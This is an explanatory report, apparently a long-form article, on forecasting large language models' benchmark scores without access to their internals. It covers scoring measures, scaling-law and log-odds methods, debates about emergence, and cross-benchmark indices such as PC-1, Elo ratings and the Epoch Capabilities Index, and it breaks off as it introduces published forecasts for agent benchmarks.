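# Predicting which benchmark tasks large language models will solve, without knowing their internals

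## What is being predicted, and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting a large language model's benchmark results means estimating how well it will do on a test before anyone has run that test. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, which lets it answer questions, write code or summarise a document. Test designers, developers, regulators and buyers often have to make decisions before results are available. Most of them also cannot inspect the model's internals, so they rely on its public record and visible behaviour.

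### Models, benchmarks and harnesses

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are the model's weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance when it makes mistakes on the training data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, so no specification lists what the finished model can do. When the model processes an input, each unit takes on a temporary value, called its activation. The model's internals are its weights, its activations and whatever the developer has not disclosed about its training.

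A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. A vision-language model takes both images and text as input.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare models. A typical item, invented here as an example, is "Paint a wooden cube red on all six faces, then cut it into 27 equal small cubes. How many small cubes have exactly two red faces?" An answer that matches the answer key, 12, earns one point. The benchmark score is usually the percentage of items that earn the point. Other benchmarks use longer tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, which are scored by running tests on the repaired code.

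The harness is the software around a model during a test. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and sets the number of attempts. On the cube item, one harness might let the model write and run a short program, while another allows only text. A strict harness might reject "twelve" because the answer key has "12". *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey that has not been peer-reviewed, goes further and argues that the harness now determines what a benchmark score means.

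The number of attempts alone can change a score substantially. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, gives the example of a model that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the model's expected score is 0.75³, or about 42%, when it must succeed in all three of three attempts, and about 98% when one success in three is enough. A forecast of "75%" for this model could therefore be right or badly wrong depending on the scoring rule, so a usable forecast names the harness as well as the benchmark.

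### Three different questions

People who ask whether a model "will be able to do" a benchmark may mean any of three things:

- The item question: which items will a given model solve? The answer is a probability for each item.
- The score question: what score will a given model get on a benchmark it has not yet taken? The answer is a percentage.
- The date question: when will the best model available reach a given score? The answer is a date, or better, a range of dates with probabilities.

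A good answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes predictability as a research field of its own, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, each with an expected success rate of 62.5%. The score question has the same answer for all six. But one system's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on how foggy it is, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can predict fairly well whether a trip in either will succeed. For two of the others, no simple rule based on fog and bends separates good trips from bad, so the passenger has only the 62.5% average to go on.

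Averaging the forecasts for individual items gives a forecast of the overall score. If the probabilities over 100 items average 0.6, the expected score is 60%. A score forecast does not determine the item forecasts, because an enormous number of patterns of right and wrong answers produce a score of 60%.

The date question also depends on models that may not exist when the forecast is made, because the best model changes each year. The arrival of a new model depends on how much developers spend, what they train for and when they release it. A forecaster who understands well what makes a benchmark hard can still miss the date by two years.

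### What the forecaster may know

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts the access that an outside examiner may have to a model into four categories. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access covers part of the system's internals, and white-box access covers the whole system, including weights and activations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and tested the model. A forecaster can rearrange these categories into four steps.

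| What the forecaster has | Examples | Term in Casper and colleagues | Without internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public facts only | release date, published scores, published training compute, the wording of the benchmark | the public part of outside-the-box | yes |
| The model's visible answers | replies to other questions, a small test on sample items | black-box | yes |
| The developer's records | undisclosed training data and error curves, results of smaller models from the same series | outside-the-box | no |
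| Weights and activations | measurements taken inside the network while it runs | white-box | no |

A forecast that uses only information from the upper two rows is an outside forecast. Whether a fact is public or internal depends more on disclosure than on the kind of fact. For example, the amount of computation used to train a model is internal unless the developer has published it. The lower rows also don't form a strict order in which each level of access includes the one before. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that people with white-box access can usually see the weights but not the training data.

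Some services return each answer with the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose, which is a borderline case. Casper and colleagues class such probabilities as grey-box information, and a method that depends on them needs more than the visible answer.

A forecaster may use the model's replies to other items, but not its reply to the item being predicted, because judging an answer the model has already given is grading rather than forecasting. The forecaster need not be a person. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes human judgement, the system's own estimate of its chances, and the predictions of a separate program trained on earlier test results.

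The information in each successive row of the table is harder to obtain, but doing without it has specific drawbacks. Without the training data, a forecaster cannot check whether it included the benchmark's items, and a model that has seen the answers before may score well for that reason alone. Most people still have to work with the upper rows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. If a model has not been built yet, it has no answers to read, so a forecaster has only public facts and the answers of its predecessors.

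The prior expectation is the score or probability that a forecaster states before seeing any result on the task. Anyone who can query the model can then do a trial run on a small random sample of items and revise the prior expectation before running the full benchmark.

### Measuring the error

For forecasts of benchmark scores, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and measured score in percentage points. If a forecaster predicts 30%, 50% and 70% on three benchmarks and the model scores 20%, 40% and 60%, each forecast is off by 10 points, so the mean absolute error is 10 points.

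Correlation measures whether forecasts and results rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the example just given it is 1, although every forecast was too high. If the forecasts are instead 42%, 40% and 38% and the results are 38%, 40% and 42%, the mean absolute error is under 3 points but the correlation is −1, because the forecaster ranked the benchmarks in reverse order. Somebody choosing which of three tasks to give a model should care about correlation, while somebody who needs a minimum score should care about absolute error. A claim that a method "predicts performance" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

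Item forecasts are probabilities, and they are usually measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a solved item and 0 for a failed one. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the model solves the item and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails, so confident mistakes raise the score a lot.

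Forecasters minimize their expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an event whose true probability is 0.7. A forecaster who says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. Even the best possible forecast may not score zero, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, and no forecaster can predict all of that variation.

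Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the model solves the items. If a forecaster gives each of 100 items a 70% chance of being solved and the model solves about 70, the forecasts are well calibrated. If the model solves 50, the forecaster was overconfident.

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing which items a model will solve. If the model solves 60 of a benchmark's 100 items, a forecaster who gives every item a 60% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another forecaster gives 90% to 60 of the items, of which the model solves 54, and 15% to the other 40, of which it solves 6. Her forecasts are just as well calibrated, but her Brier score is better, at 0.105, because she separated the likely successes from the likely failures.

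A forecast's score has to be compared with that of a baseline forecast, a simple rule that a real forecast should beat, such as "no change", "the trend continues" or "the average score". Suppose the best model scored 62% last year, the yearly gain has been 6 points, and a forecaster predicts 75% for this year. If the result is 70%, she misses by 5 points. That is better than "no change", which misses by 8, but worse than "the trend continues", which misses by 2. Whether she showed any skill depends on the baseline, and "no change" is a weak one in a field that moves this fast.

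Baselines matter most when models solve nearly all or nearly none of a benchmark's tasks, because a constant guess then has almost no error and an elaborate method can hardly improve on it. Chance also limits how accurate a forecast can be. If a model's underlying success rate is 60% and the benchmark has 100 independent items, the measured score will typically vary by about 5 points either way, so an average error of 4 points would be close to the best possible.

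Researchers often back-test a forecasting method because waiting for new results is slow. They fit the method to older results and check its forecasts against later results that are already known. A back-test is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the person who designed the method may have known the later results.

### S-curves and log-odds

Many benchmark scores follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as they near the maximum. The shape is easier to understand in odds than in percentages. A success rate of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. If those odds double every six months, the score goes 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%, 95%. The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but someone watching only the percentages would see two years of slow progress, then a sudden breakthrough, then a plateau.

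Converting success rates to log-odds turns the curve back into a line. The log-odds of a success rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. A rise from 2% to 4% takes the log-odds from −3.89 to −3.18, a step of 0.71. Rises from 10% to 18.5%, from 50% to 67%, and from 96% to 98% are also steps of about 0.71, although the four gains range from 2 to 17 percentage points.

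In the doubling example, the same six-month timing error makes a score forecast wrong by 17 points if the benchmark is in the middle of its climb, but by 4 points if it is near the top. It is therefore risky to compare mean absolute errors across benchmarks without considering where each one was on its curve.

On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, blind guessing scores 25%, so the fitted curve has to start there, and a score of 30% is barely better than chance. The top of the curve may lie below 100% because benchmarks contain faulty items. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks where the model had to write a script but wasn't told where to save it, while the tests looked in one particular place. At exactly 0% or 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the analyst has to make a small correction before using them.

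A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. Near saturation, a remaining gap of two points may reflect errors in the answer key rather than the models' abilities.

### Who uses the forecasts, and what a wrong one costs

Benchmark designers need to predict how well models will do on their items. If they underestimate the models, the benchmark saturates soon after release and most of the work of writing it is wasted. If they overestimate them, every model scores near zero and the scores can't be used to distinguish better models from worse ones.

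Developers use forecasts to prepare safeguards. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page) commits signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of the signatories has discussed pooling these estimates into an industry-wide view. A developer may release a dangerous ability without safeguards if its forecast date is too late, and spends money and restricts users for no benefit if the date is too early.

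Policymakers face the same problem over a longer period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma", in which rules made too early may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society exposed. A forecast gives policymakers one of the few ways to act before the evidence is complete, but a bad forecast leads them to make mistakes sooner.

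*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the American standards agency NIST, lists buyers, such as procurement specialists and business decision-makers, among the users of evaluation reports. A firm that misjudges what a coding assistant can do either pays for the tool and then for repairs to its work, or keeps doing by hand what it could have automated. Even accurate score forecasts leave buyers with some risk, because pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in practice.

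For most of these people, an error in one direction does far more harm than the same error in the other, and neither the mean absolute error nor the Brier score reflects this. A developer worried about a dangerous ability has to plan for the early end of the range of dates, while a buyer about to lay off staff has to plan for the late end. A probability distribution can give both of them the range they need, which a single date can't.

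## Predicting scores from training compute and loss

Larger language models trained on more text usually score higher on benchmarks, so one way to forecast a bigger model's score is to extend the trend from existing models. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text.

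Training compute predicts a model's loss more reliably than it predicts benchmark scores. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens and expressed in nats. At a loss of 2.0 nats, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e⁻², or about 14%.

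### From size to loss to score

Researchers therefore often forecast in two steps, from N and D to loss and from loss to score. For the loss, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a standard formula from research on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's scale and its performance:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

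The term with N shrinks as the model grows, the term with D shrinks as the training text grows, and E is a floor that no amount of either can lower. An S-curve then turns the loss L into a benchmark score:

Score(L) = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here b is the score from blind guessing, a is the distance from b to the top of the curve, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. If a is positive, k must be negative, because scores rise as loss falls. The analyst finds all these constants by fitting the two formulas to existing models.

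In an invented example, a forecaster knows how three small models scored on a benchmark of four-option questions and wants to predict the score of a larger model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | 3.20 | 25.6% |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 2.40 | 32.5% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.00 | 47.5% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | forecast: 1.80 | forecast: 59% |

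Each row has ten times the parameters and ten times the text of the row above, so it takes 100 times the compute. The loss falls by 0.8 and then by 0.4. If the drops keep halving, the next one is 0.2, which gives a loss of 1.80 for the large model and a floor E of 1.60. (In the formula, this corresponds to α and β of about 0.3.)

Guessing scores 25%, so b is 0.25, and a is 0.75 if a perfect model would score 100%. The 100-million model is 10% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the 1-billion model is 30% of the way. In log-odds these are −2.20 and −0.85, a gain of 1.35 for a 0.4-nat drop in loss. A further drop of 0.2 nats should add about 0.68, bringing the log-odds to −0.17. That is 46% of the way, or a score of 59%.

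The forecast gets much worse if the forecaster has only the two weakest models. Even if she knows the large model's loss, her forecast depends heavily on how far the smallest model's score of 25.6% is above guessing. If that model had scored 26.6% by luck, the forecast would fall from about 58% to about 46%. On a benchmark of 1,000 items, chance alone typically moves a score near 26% by more than a percentage point.

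### Accuracy on past models

David Owen back-tested the two-step method in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He fitted the curves to the weaker models and tested them on the strongest. The benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 varied tasks; and a harder subset of BIG-Bench.

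Forecasts of overall scores had a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points at ten times the compute of the models used for fitting, and the error grew as forecasts extended further. Forecasts for single tasks were less reliable. They were more accurate than baselines of chance and the task's average score, and more than half had an error below 10%, but a minority had much larger errors, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Averaging over many tasks hides these errors because some of them cancel out.

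Owen also found that forecasts made only from weak models did poorly, for the reason the worked example shows. A small error in the predicted score can still mean a large error in the predicted date of reaching a given score. His extrapolation had models passing the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but he put the chance at 90% only with about eight times that compute.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other tasks, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

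That figure is partly a result of the strict criterion, which counts a task as irregular if its score follows an S-curve, even though Owen fitted S-curves. But a curve that fits in hindsight may have been impossible to predict from its flat beginning, and the other irregular patterns don't fit an S-curve.

The same study found that small choices of method can change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one research group's models showed a clean trend, while another group's models, tested with fewer answer options per question, showed a curve that changed direction. On CoQA, a reading test, one training dataset looked better than another when the analysts measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a trend published for a task will hold in a different setup.

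### Emergence, and whether the scoring rule creates it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls abilities with this flat-then-sudden pattern emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them and larger models have them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until scores jumped at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. By definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

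Their most instructive case is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested the architecture might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but used about eight times the compute, then scored above chance. A forecaster who assumed scores would stay flat would have been wrong, and the developers' explanation, though plausible, was wrong too.

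Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule produces most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an n-token answer right independently with probability p, and earns a point only if every token is right. Its expected score is then pⁿ. For a five-token answer, as p rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady improvement on each token looks like a sudden jump on the benchmark.

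"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule. When answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect match, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as models grew. Under the strict rule, but with many more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. The paper also examined a published list of emergent abilities on BIG-Bench and found that over 92% of them appeared under two all-or-nothing rules, exact match and multiple choice.

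Several replies dispute how widely this holds. Wei and colleagues had already seen loss on six emergent tasks improve before the scores did, but noted that they could not use this to predict when the scores would start to rise. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same data and found that MMLU scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, whatever the model's size. The threshold remained when they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the probability the model gave to the correct option.

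The Brier score improved before the threshold in their models, but this may not support Schaeffer and colleagues, because a model can improve its Brier score by learning to spread its probability evenly over four options, without knowing any more answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the statistic behind part of the BIG-Bench analysis. Successive scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below the statistic's threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

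Too few data points can also make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) plotted many more models on four "emergent" BIG-Bench tasks and got smooth S-curves. It could often forecast the rise from models that scored barely above chance, but only by using a common ability factor inferred from other benchmarks. Forecasts based on raw compute were considerably worse.

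So the scoring rule explains many of the jumps but probably not all. A forecaster still has to predict the score under the benchmark's own rule, and a smooth underlying quantity helps only if the forecaster can measure it and knows how it converts into a score. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) tried to track success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect, but acknowledges that on tasks with emergence it only fitted curves and did not predict results.

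Multiple-choice questions add another difficulty, which *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces to the probability a model puts on the wrong options. Suppose that, as a model grows, its probability for the right option rises from 30% to 40%, while its probability for one wrong option rises from 25% to 45%. The model now gets the question wrong, even though it puts more probability on the right option than before. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

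### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

The best-known advance prediction by this route comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI registered a forecast of its results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The forecast used only models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The quantity that followed a smooth curve was the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that solve a problem:

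−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where C is compute and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The company reports that the forecasts were very accurate on the third-easiest group, which it shows in a chart, and almost as good on the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

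This forecast was made in advance, unlike Owen's back-test, and its factor of 1,000 is far larger than his factor of ten. However, the method required every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in many attempts. It could therefore show how a weak ability already present in small models would grow, but not when a missing ability would appear.

In the same report, OpenAI describes a task on which smaller models' results suggested the wrong trend for larger ones. The task, Hindsight Neglect, was a winner in a prize competition for examples of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. It asks whether a bet was worth taking. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the prompt first shows bets whose outcomes matched the odds, so that good bets won and bad bets lost. In the test question, the outcome goes against the odds. For example, a man might accept a bet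 with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and happen to win. He should have declined, but a model that has picked up the rule "winning means it was a good bet" gets the question wrong.

Larger models had made this mistake more often than smaller ones, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extrapolated the decline would have wrongly predicted a low score for GPT-4, even though the evidence seemed to support it. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

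### What developers can do with small models

Developers can train a series of small models solely to make a forecast. Bhagia and colleagues call this series a model ladder. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same architecture and data mix as two larger target models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training the ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train the two targets. The targets took roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder.

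Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the two-step forecast was off by an average of 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU, it came within 2 points. Predicting scores directly from N and D, without first predicting loss, raised the average error above 30 points. The loss was specific to each benchmark and measured how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answers, so calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities.

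Some benchmarks were harder to predict, and the small models' losses helped identify them in advance. When a small model's loss on a benchmark fluctuated a lot near the end of training, the forecast for the large model tended to be bad. The good results also depend on the answer format. Bhagia and colleagues scored each model by which answer text it gave the highest probability, because only models with several billion parameters can pick an option by its letter. A ladder that stops at 1.3 billion parameters therefore can't be used to forecast scores in the letter format.

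*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) offers a partial solution to the problem of predicting abilities that small models lack entirely. The researchers found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They fitted a curve to this shift and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which an untuned model should start to improve.

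On four benchmarks, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. An error of that size in L₀ would change the forecast in the worked example above by about 6 points. The method also gave little advance warning. It predicted the threshold on MMLU using models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it, but on CommonsenseQA it needed models with about half. Snell and colleagues contrast this with the 1,000-fold gap in compute that OpenAI reported for predicting abilities already visible in small models.

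Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, replaced general loss with measurements taken while a model reads an expert's worked solution. At each token, they recorded how highly the model ranked the expert's token and how uncertain the model was, giving more weight to informative tokens. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when it reads them.

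They tried this on 18 reasoning models from six families, using six difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. Combinations of these measurements ranked the models on benchmarks left out of the fitting with an average rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. These correlations measure only how well the order of the models was predicted, not their actual scores. In a separate test, they used early stages of a model's training to forecast its later scores over an 18-fold range of compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

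Small models may also mislead because they are poorly tuned, which may explain many earlier failures at small scale. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the regular relationship between scale and loss extends down to models with only 4 million parameters if researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. The trend was not visible with 4 different settings per model size, clear but imprecise with 64, and accurate only with 256.

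They are still cautious about long-range forecasts, because small errors grow the further the forecast extends. In the worked example, a loss of 2.02 instead of 2.00 for the third model would raise the forecast loss by 0.04 and the estimated floor by almost 0.08. They recommend small experiments for deciding between two model designs trained on the same data. Once the data changes, the same loss no longer implies the same abilities, and small experiments are of limited use for predicting what a large model will do.

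### Why the method is weaker for outsiders

An outsider often doesn't know the values needed for the first formula. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders can try to estimate compute, and a moderate error need not ruin the forecast. In the worked example, a threefold error in compute would change the predicted score by only about 2 points.

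Missing information about the training data hurts predictions more. The constants in both formulas apply to one series of models trained on one mix of text, so an outsider who pools models from several developers may be fitting one curve to data that follow several. She usually can't measure the models' losses on a common text either, because that requires the probability each model assigns to each word. Anyone can measure these losses for models with published weights, though.

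Another problem is that the formulas describe only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 scored about the same on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning, so a forecaster at the time could base predictions almost entirely on pretraining compute.

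An outsider can't use the two formulas to predict the scores of reasoning models. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length, so two models with the same pretraining can score very differently on a mathematics benchmark, and neither N nor D accounts for the gap. Patel and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 for ordinary loss, which is consistent with this, but their models also differed in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning may be only part of the cause. An outsider can still use the formulas when a developer publishes the size, data and scores of several models in one series. However, the forecast applies to the next model in that series as it comes out of pretraining, and customers usually get a model that has had further training.

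## Predicting scores from release dates and other benchmarks

An outsider often doesn't know how much compute went into a model, but she usually knows when the developer released it and how it scored on other benchmarks. Those scores indicate how capable the model is in general. Release dates show how fast the best models have been improving, which lets her estimate how capable the next one will be.

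### Why scores on different benchmarks move together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto measured this tendency on 77 models from 21 families (series of models of different sizes trained in a similar way). Their eight benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics and programming.

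Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most, called the first principal component or PC-1. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components together for about 97%. PC-1 is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, so they interpret it as general capability. The second component emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming.

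Scores probably move together because more training improves many abilities at once. Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, and those differences show up in a model's scores but not in its raw compute.

The 80% figure would probably be lower for a narrower set of models. A model with 70 billion parameters beats one with 1 billion at almost everything, so a sample containing both will show strong correlations. Among the leading models of a single month, general capability differs less, so each model's particular strengths matter more.

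### Predicting one benchmark from the others

Ruan and colleagues turn this pattern into a forecast in four steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on several standard benchmarks, using the same harness for all of them where possible.
2. Calculate the first three principal components, which reduces each model's row of scores to three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃.
3. Take the models that already have a result on the target benchmark and fit an S-curve to their error rates: error = h / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α. The fit chooses the weights β, the constant α and the highest error rate h, which is below 1 if guessing earns some points.
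4. Calculate S₁, S₂ and S₃ for the new model from its standard scores, and read its error rate off the curve.

Step 1 must exclude the target benchmark and anything that nearly contains it. For example, Ruan and colleagues dropped GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before predicting scores on arithmetic.

They also tried the method on two agent benchmarks, in which a model takes many actions in a row to complete a task. Curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the predictions relied heavily on programming scores. However, the test set had only three data points, with both models on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The formulas they registered in May 2024 provided a better test. By September, 20 newer models had come out, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas still predicted scores accurately on tasks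 that earlier researchers had called emergent.

A benchmark designer needs results from only a few models to fit the curve. When Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 12 of their 47 weaker models, chosen to cover the range of capabilities well, the forecasts were almost as good as with all 47.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, measured the error in predicting one benchmark from others. Using 38 models and six benchmarks, they left out the benchmark they wanted to predict and calculated PC-1, the first principal component, from the other five. They reported the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight than the mean absolute error does. The error was 6.8 percentage points when predicting from PC-1, 10.2 from training compute and 14.6 from release date. Release date is a poor predictor for an arbitrary model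 because developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

### Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index

PC-1 requires every model to have been tested on roughly the same benchmarks, and it stops rising once models have saturated all of them. Two other measures avoid at least one of these problems.

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two models and choose the one they prefer. The Elo system from chess converts these choices into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of comparisons. Elo has no maximum and covers nearly every leading model. It predicted the six benchmarks with an error of 8.0 points, slightly worse than PC-1. But a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, so a forecast of "1,500 Elo in 2027" refers to the strength that 1,500 represents among today's models.

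The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes in full, resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when C equals D. Epoch estimates all three together from a large table of scores, without using dates or compute figures. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if other models link the benchmarks they took. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of its capability.

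The scale itself is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models have meaning.

The slope determines how quickly a benchmark goes from hard to easy. Epoch gives two examples, both with a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, has a slope of 0.21, so scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 index points. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points. If the best models gain 14 points a year, this rise would take about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

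### Six routes to a forecast

All of these methods need some scores from the model in question. To use them on a model that doesn't exist yet, a forecaster also has to predict its PC-1, Elo or ECI. Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of predicting future models' scores. Two fit an S-curve directly from training compute or release date to the benchmark score. The other four first fit a straight line from compute or date to PC-1 or Elo, and then an S-curve from there to the score.

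They were interested in the best available models, so they fitted the straight lines only to models that had beaten every earlier one (or every one trained with less compute). For the back-test, they sorted the 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each route to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points for the best models.

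| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts scores much better for leading models than for models in general. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that, among leading models, release date reflects both growing compute and better training methods, whereas compute doesn't reflect the better methods.

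The small differences in the table aren't very reliable, because each group contained few record-setting models. Some test periods were also only two months long. The best score on a benchmark doesn't usually change much in two months, so an error of 8 or 9 points over that time gives little reason to trust a forecast for the following year.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then published forecasts for three agent benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests bug fixing in real software, Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges, and RE-Bench tests research engineering in machine learning, where a score of 1 matches human experts. They predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because developers no longer disclose compute and nearly all leading models have Elo ratings.

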